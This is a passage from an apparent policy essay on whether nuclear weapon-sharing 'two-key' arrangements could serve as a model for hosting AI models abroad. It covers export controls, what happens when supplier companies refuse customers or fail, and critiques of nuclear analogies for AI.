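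The wide civilian use of AI models is a good argument against putting two keys on every model. A rule that blocks one use in five to prevent a rare misuse makes no sense for a model that mostly translates letters and writes software. It would be better to require two keys only for the few models, or the few functions, that could do great harm. But wide civilian use also makes the host country's problem worse. Its hospitals can stay open while an American bomb remains in its vault, but if it has built a model into its public services, it may need that model every day.

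Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no scarce input like plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have brought advanced ones into China despite American controls, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. Horowitz and Kahn add that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality, so a slightly worse model may do nearly as well. American controls on encryption software in the 1990s support their argument, because the knowledge spread anyway and the US government had dismantled most of the controls by 2000.

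Belfield would reply that far fewer companies make the essential parts of AI chips than make controlled nuclear goods. A better answer here is Woodward and Rogoyski's point that even controls which eventually fail may seriously harm a host that goes without the best models for months or years. Horowitz and Kahn mainly criticise attempts to stop AI from spreading, whereas a two-key agreement needs only a host that wants a particular model and has nothing as good. Models with published weights may catch up completely. The supplier would then lose its power, the host would no longer need the agreement, and the nuclear cases would have been useful only for a while.

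Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The differences they identify include AI's speed of development, the difficulty of monitoring software, and the lack of a consensus about its dangers like the one about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz adds that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. But she argues that even a loose comparison can supply concepts, show what has failed before and make ambitious ideas easier to discuss, and that finding a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a lesson. This is a fair defence, but it would justify almost any comparison. The comparison between warheads and weights needs to be justified by specific results, such as the finding that a second key does not help a host that fears the other key-holder will refuse.

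The hardest objection to answer concerns private suppliers. Douglas built the Thors and Chrysler built the Jupiters, but neither company had any say in a launch. Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse a customer, and their government can also make them refuse. If the company and the government each independently have a 0.9 chance of agreeing, the host's chance of getting the model falls to 0.81. A company that earns much of its revenue abroad has an incentive to keep serving foreign customers, but the American order in June overrode that incentive.

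A company that supplies a model can also fail. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the leading developers as commercially fragile, because they have borrowed and spent far ahead of their earnings and depend on investors' continued confidence. They think another firm would probably buy a developer in trouble, but the new owner might change the price or develop new models more slowly. Countries that hosted American nuclear weapons worried that the United States would abandon them, but not that it would fail. An agreement on model weights would have to specify who receives the supplier's key if the company fails or is sold.
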